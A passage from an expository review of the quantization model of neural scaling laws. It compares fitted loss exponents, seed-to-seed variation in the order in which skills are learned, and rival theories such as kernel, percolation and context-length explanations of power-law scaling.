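Like the addition test, this one used inputs unlike those in training, and the quantization model makes no clear prediction about such inputs. On text like the training data, lacking a quantum raises a network's loss, so training should push the network more strongly to learn it.

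*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. It follows ten initialisations at each of the five smaller Pythia sizes and finds that some abilities appear abruptly and at random times. Performance on a task improved sharply when the network learned the attention patterns that the task needs. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the timing of induction heads hardly varied between seeds. This may be because networks get constant practice at copying from repeated text, but far less practice at the patterns that more specialised tasks need.

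If the moment at which a skill arrives is partly random, so is the order of any two skills that usually arrive close together.

### Starting weights or the order of the data

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so most of these studies cannot show which one matters. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues tested each separately in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), using 160-million-parameter Pythia models. Three runs differed only in their starting weights, and three others differed only in data order.

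They did not test skills. They measured how far each piece of training text moved the network towards its final weights. If an update Δ takes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, and the final weights are θ*, its influence is

2Δ · (θ* − θ) − |Δ|²

which is the amount by which the update reduces the squared distance to the end point. With a single weight that starts at 0 and will end at 10, an update of 1 reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81, so its influence is 19. An update that moves the weight away from 10 has a negative influence.

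Literary text was relatively influential early in training, and scientific and technical text became more influential later. This shift appeared across model sizes and in every seed except one of the two failed 410-million-parameter runs. The pattern barely changed when only the starting weights differed, and varied somewhat more when the data order differed. Nishida and colleagues cautiously conclude that data order may have the larger effect.

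There were only three runs of each kind, and the influence of a type of text is very different from the order in which networks learn skills. Changing the data order for Pythia also changes which stretches of text appear side by side, because the training software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences of fixed length.

Other results differ, so which factor matters more probably depends on what one measures. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in which the two factors contributed equally to the variation in performance. In the eight runs described in *Physics of Language Models*, changing only the starting weights made benchmark scores vary greatly.

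### Order, timing and outcome

The evidence for a shared order is strongest for broad skills that models learn at very different times. Models from different families learn copying before arithmetic, and the same grammatical challenges are easy for small networks with different seeds. The evidence is too coarse to show whether the order repeats for skills that models normally learn close together.

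The timing of when skills appear is less consistent between runs than their order. It depends on model size and training settings, and even with these fixed it ranges from very regular for induction heads to random for some specialised abilities. A developer who has seen one run could reasonably expect the next model to learn copying before arithmetic, but should be wary of predicting the training step at which it learns either.

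Apart from occasional failed runs, runs of the same model with different random seeds end with similar average loss and similar scores on many benchmarks. They can still differ in individual answers, in their predictions for rare words, and in which of two rules they apply to unfamiliar input. A safety test on one run is therefore better evidence about the average behaviour of the other runs than about their behaviour in unusual situations.

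A more direct test of a shared order is already possible. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested on their 91 tasks was the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and van der Wal and colleagues have published ten runs of that model, with checkpoints only about 2 billion tokens apart for most of training. Researchers could test all ten runs on the same tasks and compare the order in which they learn the tasks that every run learns. This would show how much of the order stays the same when only the seed changes.

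## Predictions for loss as parameters and data grow

The quantization model predicts that a single number, α, determines how loss falls with parameters, data and training steps. Measuring one of the three scaling exponents should therefore be enough to predict the other two. Loss curves can test this prediction, but they cannot show the order in which a network learns its skills.

### Predicting the data exponent

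A network that is short only of parameters should have α_N = α, and one that is short only of data should have α_D = α/(1+α). Together these give a relation between two measurable quantities:

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

Kaplan and colleagues measured both exponents in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to over 400 training runs at DeepMind. Their work produced a model called Chinchilla, and researchers use the same name for the formula:

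L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

E is the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the individual runs from a published figure, refitted the formula and got different exponents. The last two rows of the table come from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which applies the formula to two sets of runs that repeat the same text many times.

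| Fit | α_N measured | α_D predicted | α_D measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Repeated text, first set | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Repeated text, second set | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The relation matches the five fits poorly. At a minimum, it implies that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, and two of the fits contradict even that. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to the predicted relation than to the equal exponents that other theories predict, but the refit removed that support. Michaud and colleagues also pointed to an older collection of measurements by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which α_D was mostly smaller than α_N. They judged the published exponents as a whole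 "too messy to definitively support or contradict" the model.

Much of the disagreement between the fitted exponents comes from the loss floor, which Kaplan and colleagues did not include in their fit. Suppose the floor is 1.8 nats, a network's loss is 0.8 nats above it, and this reducible part falls with an exponent of 0.35. These numbers are close to those of the Chinchilla refit. Ten times the parameters would then leave 0.36 nats above the floor, so the total loss would fall from 2.6 to 2.16 nats. Fitting those two totals without a floor would give an exponent of 0.08. The exponents 0.076 and 0.35 can therefore describe nearly the same curve.

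Only the larger number is an estimate of α, because α describes the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor. If that estimate is right, halving the reducible loss takes about 7 times as many parameters, and language has a much shorter tail of rare quanta than an α of 0.076 would imply.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of their parameter counts, which matters most for small networks, where the tables hold a large share of the parameters. The meaning of D also varies. In most large training runs the network sees nearly every token only once, so D measures the length of training as much as the amount of text. The fits are also sensitive to which runs are included. When the researchers dropped the five runs with the most text from the first repeated-text set, α_D fell from 0.29 to 0.19, a change about as large as the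 worst discrepancy in the table.

It helps to take both exponents from the same networks and the same text, as Michaud and colleagues did with Pythia. They measured 0.083 for parameters, which predicts 0.077 for training steps. The exponents for steps came out between 0.037 and 0.06, so the sign of the difference was right but its size was not. (They measured these along single runs. A network partway through a run is still making large updates, and its loss is higher than that of a run designed to end at the same step.)

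### Sparse parity and the Domino model

The measured exponents differ from the predicted ones even on multitask sparse parity, which is built to satisfy the theory's premises. At α = 0.4, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.45 for training steps, while the theory predicts 0.29. Accounting for the faster learning of rare subtasks raises the prediction only to about 0.35.

The length of the list could explain the rest. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, but this task has only 500, so after n of them the remaining loss is roughly proportional to

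n^−0.4 − 500^−0.4

The second term makes the curve steeper as n approaches 500. With the measured learning times, the exponent would average about 0.43 as the network goes from 5 subtasks to 20, and about 0.58 as it goes from 20 to 100. A measured exponent of 0.45 is therefore consistent with the theory when both effects are included. Nobody knows how many quanta language has, so it is unclear how much a finite list would distort the exponents for language.

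The Domino model gives a different exponent. If a network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each, n grows in proportion to S and the reducible loss falls as S^−α, so α_S equals α, which is 0.4 here. This is closer to 0.45 than 0.29 is, but a list of 500 subtasks would raise the Domino figure too, to about 0.49 over the range from 5 to 20 learned subtasks. The learning times are better evidence, and as described earlier, they fall between the two models' predictions.

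For language, Domino dynamics would make the exponents for parameters and training steps equal. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are nearly equal, but the Pythia exponents are not.

The Domino model would leave the exponent for unique text at α/(1+α), because faster learning does not add examples of a skill to a text that has too few. It therefore predicts a larger data exponent when networks see each token once than when they repeat a small corpus. The table shows this pattern, with α_D about equal to α_N in the refit and well below it in both sets of repeated-text runs. But those runs also differ from Chinchilla's in network size, text and training method. A fair comparison would train the same networks on the same text, with and without repetition.

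The two predictions also differ on how much text a larger network should get. Under the original model, D must grow as N^(1+α) to avoid wasting parameters or text. At α = 0.35, a network with ten times the parameters needs about 22 times the text. Under the Domino model, it needs ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, and the refitted exponents imply about nine times the text for ten times the parameters. Here too, the evidence from single-pass training favours the Domino figure.

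### When parameters and data are both scarce

The exponents so far describe a shortage of one resource while the other is plentiful. Training runs are usually short of both.

The simplest way to combine the two limits is to assume that each one separately caps the number of quanta learned. If a network has room for 1,000 quanta but its training text has enough examples for only 100, it learns 100. The lower cap then determines the loss, so doubling the size of this network would not change its loss.

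Real networks do not behave this way. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks need less data to reach a given loss. In the first set of repeated-text runs, networks of five sizes trained on the same 100 million tokens, and the loss fell with every increase in size, from 3.62 nats at 72 million parameters to 3.34 at 1.4 billion. More text also lowered the loss at each size, so neither network size nor data was the only limit.

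A softer rule adds the reciprocals of the two caps. If parameters alone would allow n_N quanta and data alone would allow n_D, the network learns n, where

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

If both caps are 100, the network learns only 50 quanta. If n_N rises to 1,000 and the text stays the same, it learns 91. A larger network also needs less text to learn the same number of quanta. To learn 50, the network with n_N = 1,000 needs only enough text for 53 quanta instead of 100, which at α = 0.35 is less than half as many tokens.

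The loss formula follows by substitution. The cap n_N is proportional to N, n_D is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α. With the constants collected in A and B,

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

If text is unlimited, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. If parameters are unlimited, it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The formula therefore includes both single-resource laws as limiting cases. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* credits it to Michaud's January 2026 essay and calls it the Quanta law. However, the three premises don't require adding reciprocals, and many other rules have the same two limits.

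The Chinchilla formula adds two losses, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. If either shortage alone would cause the same reducible loss, the formula predicts twice that loss when both occur together. The Quanta law multiplies the loss by 2^α, which is about 1.27 at α = 0.35. Under the rule that only the tighter cap determines the loss, the second shortage adds no loss.

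Because the Chinchilla formula adds separate losses for parameters and data, it also predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whether the network has a million parameters or a trillion. Under the Quanta law, a small network gains little from the extra text because it has no room for what it could learn from it, while a large network gains more.

### Twenty combinations of size and text

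*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this difference in June 2026, using networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of web text: 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, the paper searched for the best learning rate, number of passes through the text and strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so discourages a network from memorising its training text. The chosen runs made between 16 and 64 passes.

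They then fitted four formulas to the 20 losses. Besides the Chinchilla formula and the Quanta law, they used one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which gives less weight to repeated tokens and surplus parameters. The fourth is their own extension of the Quanta law, called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The extra constant ρ controls how sharply the network switches from one limit to the other. The formula is the Quanta law at ρ = 1, and as ρ grows it approaches the rule that the tighter cap sets the loss.

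The table shows each formula's root-mean-square error in nats. For the middle column of errors, the researchers fitted the formulas without the five runs on 400 million tokens, then used them to predict the losses of those runs. The last column uses a second set of runs, from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026).

| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 runs | Predicted 400M runs | Second set |
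|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest adjustable constants, yet its errors were roughly half those of the Chinchilla formula in all three tests. It also predicted the loss of runs trained on more text than those used to fit it, which is harder than matching the runs used in the fit.

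As expected, the Chinchilla formula fails because it predicts the same benefit from more data for every network. When fitted to all 20 runs, it predicts that increasing the data from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.35 nats. The fitted SoftQ formula, which follows the measurements closely, predicts a drop of 0.26 nats for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest.

This is the quantization model's best result on loss curves, but it supports only part of the model. Formulas in which the two shortages interact fit the data better. This doesn't show that the network learns discrete units, because any theory with the same two limits could use the same formula. It also doesn't test the relation between α_N and α_D on its own, since that relation is built into both the Quanta law and SoftQ. A stricter test would fit the exponent of D freely and check whether it is near 1/(1+α).

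SoftQ's advantage also shows that adding reciprocals is not quite right. The best value of ρ was 0.80 for the first set of runs, where the switch between limits was more gradual than the Quanta law implies, and 1.45 for the second, where it was sharper. The theory does not predict the value of ρ.

The fitted constants are also hard to believe as measurements of quanta. Under the Quanta law, α was 0.14 for the first set and 0.50 for the second, although the models in both sets were trained on text from the same collection. The irreducible loss was 0.23 nats in one case and 2.32 in the other. When the researchers left out the 400-million-token runs, the irreducible loss fell practically to zero. A value of zero would mean that a good enough network could predict web text with certainty.

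A low floor with a small exponent and a high floor with a large exponent give nearly the same curve over a limited range. The first set covers only a 20-fold range of sizes and a fourfold range of text. The formula predicts loss well within that range, but estimates of the frequency of rare skills based on the fitted α could be far off.

### Architectures that find some skills harder

The quantization model assumes that α is a property of the text and that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters in every architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the second assumption by allowing that an architecture may be unable to express some tasks, or may need more parameters for them. It derives better scaling for more expressive architectures.

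Suppose one architecture needs c parameters for every quantum, while another needs c for most quanta but 10c for every tenth one. If both learn the quanta in the same order, the second uses 19c parameters for each group of ten instead of 10c, so it needs 1.9 times as many parameters to reach the same loss. At a given size, it also learns fewer of the ordinary quanta, because the harder ones take up parameters that the others could have used. Merrill and colleagues likewise conclude that greater expressive power can help on tasks unrelated to the ones it newly makes possible.

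If the architecture cannot express every tenth quantum at all, its loss levels off at a higher floor, just as it does for a network that skips quanta for some other reason. In both examples α stays the same, so a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper. (A difference in the exponent would require the awkward quanta to become more common, or more expensive, further down the list.)

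The theory concerns an idealised learner. Alongside the scaling argument, Merrill and colleagues prove theorems about hybrid networks, which combine attention with recurrent layers that read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Hybrids can express some formal problems related to running computer code that networks with only one of these two kinds of layer cannot. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not show whether training on ordinary text will find them or how much of that text depends on such problems.

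The measurements come from a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Its design closely follows OLMo-3 7B but replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers. It reached the same loss on web text as OLMo-3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer. In smaller, more tightly controlled experiments, hybrids also needed fewer tokens.

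These savings are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its explanation. The attention layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced could look back only 4,096 tokens, whereas a recurrent layer can in principle carry information from any distance. That longer range alone might make the hybrid predict better, even if its ability to solve harder formal problems doesn't help.

The hybrid's scores after the main stage of training don't clearly show that its advantage comes from the kinds of problems in the theorems either. It scored 27.0 on mathematics against 23.3 for OLMo-3, but 17.1 on code against 19.6. After a further stage of training on selected data, it was slightly ahead on code, at 32.9 against 32.1. Benchmarks that ask a model to write programs may not depend much on its ability to run them step by step. To test the theory more directly, researchers could check whether the hybrid's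 advantage in loss is concentrated on tokens that require the kind of computation the theorems describe, and whether the reduction in loss on other tokens matches the capacity this frees up.

Differences in expressive power also limit how far architectures share an order of learning. Two architectures trained on the same text could learn a frequent quantum at very different points if one needs far more parameters to represent it.

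### When the recipe changes

These formulas apply when the architecture, training method and source of text are fixed. Developers change all three from one model to the next, so the quantization model does not predict how loss falls from year to year.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

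If the training recipe stays fixed and compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss should shrink by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. To speed up the decline sevenfold without changing the recipe, a developer who had been multiplying compute by 4 each year would have to multiply it by about 16,000 (4^7) each year.

The model could account for a faster decline if its constants changed with time. A better architecture might need fewer parameters per quantum, which would lower c, and a better training method might need fewer examples to learn each quantum, which would lower τ. In the repeated-text experiments, for example, stronger weight decay and retuned settings cut the loss of the 257-million-parameter network from 3.88 nats to 3.42. That is a larger drop than came from making the well-tuned network 20 times as large. Hiding random tokens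 in some of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text, when the networks had at least 200 million tokens.

The model would also have to distinguish the text a network trains on from the text that researchers test it on. If quantum k has frequency p_k in the training text and q_k in the test text, the network learns it once D p_k reaches τ, and the remaining loss is proportional to

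the sum of q_k over every quantum with D p_k < τ

If a developer doubles the share of code in the training text without adding tokens, the text will contain twice as many examples of each coding skill. On a test made of code, this has the same effect as doubling D. At a data exponent of 0.26, the reducible loss on that test would fall by 16%, while the loss on other kinds of text might rise.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks with combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These estimates are rough and may be quite different for frontier models, because the study compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, and its largest runs used only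 10^19 arithmetic operations. Still, the larger factor for data suggests that changes in p_k are at least as important to include in the quantization model as changes in c and τ.

None of this explains why OpenAI's improvement sped up in early 2026. A forum comment, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and then made several increases in compute. The commenter presents this as the default explanation that others have to improve on, but does not claim to know that it is right. In the model's terms, c and τ would have dropped suddenly while N and D rose. The fast decline should then end once the backlog of improvements and unused compute runs out. It could continue if researchers were instead finding improvements at a permanently higher rate.

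The published curve shows only the combined effect of the causes. Separating them would require knowing each model's parameter count, number of training tokens, compute and text mixture, or training a few models at the new scale with the old recipe.

These distinctions affect Pachocki's current policy proposal that developers use loss in shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

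If networks trained with one fixed recipe learn quanta in order, we can infer from a network's loss how many quanta it has learned, and therefore which ones. But the quantization model suggests that changing the training text changes the order, so two networks with the same loss on the same test may have different skills, even after pretraining alone.

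## Rival explanations of scaling and the forecasts that differ

Several other theories predict a power-law loss curve without assuming a list of discrete skills, and some of them also predict that every network learns in the same order. These theories differ from the quantization model in what they predict a network will gain when it gets larger or trains on more text.

### Fitting a surface more finely

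Suppose a network represents each text as a point on a surface, and the right prediction changes smoothly from one point to the next. The surface's dimension, d, is the number of independent ways texts can vary that affect the prediction. Sharma and Kaplan argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that a larger network could use its extra parameters to divide this surface into smaller patches and fit each one separately.

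A hilly landscape has d = 2. Covering it with tiles half as wide takes four times as many tiles, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. If each tile can tilt to follow the slope, its height error shrinks with the square of its width, so halving the width cuts the squared error by a factor of 16. For N tiles, or N parameters, this gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

where L is the loss above the floor. At d = 50 the exponent is 0.08, and halving the loss takes about 5,800 times as many parameters. The formula gives the slowest decline to expect, because a target with a simpler structure may be easier to fit.

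Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activity. The estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. When they added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, the exponent depended only on the teacher with the higher dimension. A problem that splits into independent parts can therefore scale faster than expected from its total dimension.

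The match was poor for language. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies d ≈ 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was over 90. The theory allows this, since 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent, but the dimension did not predict the exponent. Fits that include a loss floor give an exponent of 0.35, which implies d ≈ 11 and widens the gap.

### Learning modes in a fixed order

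Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new example from the answers to similar training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. The function to be learned is a sum of patterns, called modes, much as a musical sound is a sum of pure tones. Each mode has an eigenvalue, which measures how easily the kernel can fit it. Kernel regression is relevant to neural networks because extremely wide networks, trained in a certain way, behave like it.

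Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the error on each mode separately. Apart from a factor that is the same for every mode, the share of a mode's error that remains after D examples is

1 / (1 + Dλ/κ)²

where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and κ is a number common to all modes. When Dλ/κ is 1, a quarter of the error remains. At that point a mode with ten times the eigenvalue has less than 1% of its error left, and one with a tenth of the eigenvalue still has 83%. The network learns the modes in a definite order, but it learns each one gradually.

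In regression without a penalty on complicated solutions, suppose the k-th mode's contribution to the error before training is proportional to k^−a and the eigenvalues fall as k^−b. The total error after training on D examples then falls as D^−(a−1) or D^−2b, whichever is slower. In the first case, D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D modes, and the error is the sum of the contributions from the rest. The quantization model uses the same sum, with a = α + 1, but predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α) rather than α, because each new quantum takes more text to learn than the one before.

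Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, consider noisy data with the best possible penalty, and get a data exponent of

2s / (2s + 1/β)

Here s measures how smooth the target is, and the eigenvalues fall as k^−β. (Their stated assumption has 1/β in place of β, but the result needs β.) At β = 2, a target with s = 0.5 gives an exponent of 0.67, and a rougher one with s = 0.13 gives 0.34. In a mixture of several kinds of data, the kind whose eigenvalues fall most slowly sets the exponent. They present this as the mathematical origin of scaling laws, but they assume, for transformers as well, that the eigenvalues follow a power law. That power law is left unexplained, as is the one QH3 assumes for the use frequencies.

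In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly depends on the random starting weights, so every seed should learn the modes in the same order. A shared order is therefore not evidence for quanta in particular. Sudden drops in error are not unique to quanta either. When many modes have the same eigenvalue, a network learns them together, which can make the error drop suddenly. In one of Bordelon and colleagues' simulations with 20-dimensional data, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210.

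The two theories differ on what sets the order of learning. In kernel regression, the order depends on each mode's eigenvalue, which measures how easily the mode is learned, so a mode with a small eigenvalue is learned late even if it contributes a lot to the answer. Four-bit parities are common but hard, and they are learned late, which fits this explanation at least as well as an order based on usefulness.

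A fixed kernel may not describe language models well, though. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* points out that language models learn new features during training, and that this changes which examples they treat as similar.

### Clusters that join into one surface

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines quanta and surfaces in one theory. It uses percolation theory, the study of how random links join points into clusters. The points are possible inputs, and two neighbouring inputs are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. Brill treats the links as random because the encoding of the data, such as pixels or tokens, has no built-in relation to the task.

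With few links, the points form small separate clusters. Above a critical density of links, one giant cluster dominates. At the critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and in a space of six or more dimensions the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^−2. If each cluster is a quantum and its size is its use frequency, the power law that Michaud and colleagues assumed follows from the random links, with α = 1.

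Each cluster is also a four-dimensional surface, which a network can fit more or less finely. If individual clusters are easy to fit, the loss depends mostly on how many the network has learned, as in the quantization model. If they are hard to fit, the loss depends mostly on how finely the network fits the largest ones, as in the surface theory. Above the critical density, there is only one large surface. The two theories are therefore limiting cases of the same model.

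For networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the theory predicts that a network devoting n units of capacity to a cluster will have an error of 1/n on it. The best strategy is to give the k-th cluster capacity in proportion to 1/k. The first cluster gets ten times as much capacity as the tenth, and its error per example is a tenth as large. The network starts on the clusters in order of size, but keeps improving on the old ones as it adds new ones. This version of the theory therefore still has a Q Sequence, but a quantum can be partly learned.

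Brill checked the formulas on simulated clusters, and they fitted well. However, the learner was a nearest-neighbour method that was told which cluster each point belonged to, so the experiment did not test whether neural networks behave this way. For language, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 in the two Chinchilla fits. Brill takes the shortfall as a sign that language models could still scale more efficiently, but if 0.5 is the best achievable exponent, a lower measurement cannot refute the theory.

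### Context length and fixed exponents

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives the data exponent from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β, and predictions improve with the length of the context, so that the remaining uncertainty above its floor falls as n^−γ. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about D^−1/2. A network can therefore learn to use context only up to a length of about D^(1/(2β)), and the reducible loss falls as

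D^(−γ/(2β))

With β = 1, a hundred times as much text would let a network use ten times as much context. The formula has no constants to fit to the scaling curve, and its predictions closely matched the measured curves for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks on two datasets, one of short stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had to use trained networks to estimate γ, because counting how often each long context occurs would have taken far too much text, so the test was not entirely independent of neural networks.

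*Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. In this theory the loss has the form

L = L_0 + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

and the frequencies of features affect only the constants c_N and c_D. The exponent for data comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As predictions get close to certain, the gradients shrink and learning slows down in the same way for almost any data. The exponent for parameters comes from two sources of error. One is interference between features, because a network stores more of them than it has dimensions, and this falls in proportion to width. The other falls in proportion to depth, as the errors of different layers average out. Parameters grow as width squared times depth, so if width and depth both double, the network has eight times the parameters and half of each error.

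The formula fits the Chinchilla runs well when runs with too little training are excluded, and the two published data exponents lie on either side of one third. But in multitask sparse parity, changing the subtask frequencies changed the exponents, so exponents can depend on the data in some tasks. It is not yet known whether language resembles that task.

Power-law scaling may not require a power law in the data either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained networks on random walks, sequences made by moving at random between the points of a graph. Power laws fitted the losses much better than exponentials, even in settings with no explicit power law in the data. The surface theory does not obviously apply, since the data are discrete tokens with no apparent surface.

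### Frequent positions in board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the quantization model outside language. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. Its network estimates who will win from a position, and a search uses these estimates to choose moves. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency fell as a power law in its frequency rank, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

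Such a distribution makes positions a natural proxy for quanta, but they cannot be quanta themselves. The quantization model's derivation requires an exponent of α + 1 with α positive, so it fails when the exponent is 1 or less.

The networks estimated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and a standard search program needs far longer to solve them. Positions that are hard for a search program may not be equally hard for a network, however. The error also rose smoothly with rank, whereas the quantization model predicts a step between learned and unlearned quanta. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions are not independent skills. Brill's theory would also predict a smooth rise, since it assigns more capacity to common clusters than to rare ones.

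They also changed how often the trained program chose moves other than its top-ranked one. This altered both the frequencies of positions and the exponent at which playing strength grew with network size, even over a range where the program's assessment of the best moves did not change. The exponent for position frequencies and the exponent for playing strength changed together, but not in the linear relation the quantization model predicts.

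In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces from the board, so the same few nearly empty positions come up unusually often at the end of games. These positions matter little for winning, because even an unguided search can play them well. In Oware, larger networks estimated late positions better and early ones worse. During training, the largest network improved on openings and then lost some of that skill.

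The quantization model can explain why extra capacity would go to these frequent endings, but not why a network would forget a more frequent skill. Neumann and Gros propose that self-play causes the forgetting. As the program improves, the right estimate for an opening keeps changing, while the value of a nearly finished game stays the same. In ordinary pretraining the targets don't shift in this way, so the result is weak evidence about language models. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

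### Where the forecasts differ

The table compares the theories. Its last column gives the improvements that one would expect to see late in scaling if each were right.

| Theory | Exponent | What determines it | Late improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α for parameters, α/(1+α) for data | use frequencies | ever rarer skills |
| Surface | 4/d for parameters | dimension of the surface | finer distinctions everywhere |
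| Kernel (Bordelon and colleagues) | the smaller of a−1 and 2b, for data | target and eigenvalues | modes that are hard to fit |
| Percolation (Brill) | 0.5 for data | cluster sizes and dimension | rarer clusters, and finer fits to common ones |
| Context length | γ/(2β) for data | correlations and value of context | words that depend on distant text |
| Fixed exponents | 1/3 for both | softmax, width and depth | no particular kind of text |

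Two of the theories also make different predictions about repeated text. In the quantization model, extra passes cannot teach a skill that has too few examples in the corpus. *Neural Scaling Universality* holds that the number of steps limits training, so more passes over a large and varied enough dataset could keep lowering the loss. In the repeated-text experiments described earlier, new text still helped networks that had already made many passes, but those datasets held at most 400 million tokens and may have been too small to test this claim.

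Only the quantization model offers a direct way to predict when a network will gain a particular ability. If a skill helps on one token in 10 million and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the skill should appear after about 10 billion tokens. A skill ten times rarer would need ten times the text and, at α = 0.35, about 5.5 times the parameters. The surface theory and the fixed-exponent theory forecast average loss, not when abilities will appear. Kernel theory predicts when a network learns each mode, but a mode need not correspond to anything a person would call an ability.

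Forecasts from use frequency work fairly well on artificial tasks, as the parity experiments of Nam and colleagues showed. Nobody appears to have published such a forecast for a real language model and then checked it. The number of examples needed to learn a skill is unknown and probably varies between skills, and a tenfold error in that number makes the forecast wrong by the same factor. Researchers also have no agreed way to find quanta, so they cannot count how often most of them come up.

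Researchers could most easily start with facts. They could count how often each country appears with its capital in the training text, measure when a network learns half of the capitals, and predict when it will learn the rest. A wrong prediction would count against the quantization model. A correct one would support forecasting from frequency, but not the claim that networks learn facts in discrete steps, because a network that learned gradually could also take ten times as long to learn a fact that is ten times rarer.

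### What would count against each theory

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud concedes that no clean experiment could now refute the quanta hypothesis. Most failed predictions can be explained away, for example by the polygenic explanation of smooth loss curves. If two runs learn in different orders, the explanation could be that training was not optimal. If very large models keep improving on common topics, those topics may contain rare quanta too.

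The hypothesis becomes testable if its defenders commit to some of these details in advance. The version in which most tokens depend on one quantum already fits language badly. The polygenic version could still fail the tests described earlier for shared drops in loss and for a consistent learning order among equally difficult skills that differ greatly in frequency.

A loss exponent below 4/d would most clearly contradict the surface theory. With a measured dimension above 90, the exponent would have to be below about 0.044, and the published exponents for parameters are all higher. Such a loose limit also makes the theory hard to refute. The theory does not explain why training runs of the same size split into separate groups in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, although its formula concerns only the average loss.

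In Liu and colleagues' prerequisite experiments, learning two simple parities sped up the learning of a harder one, which counts against a fixed kernel as well as against independent quanta. In Bordelon and colleagues' formula, the error on one mode does not depend on what else the target contains, though they note that this partly results from their approximation.

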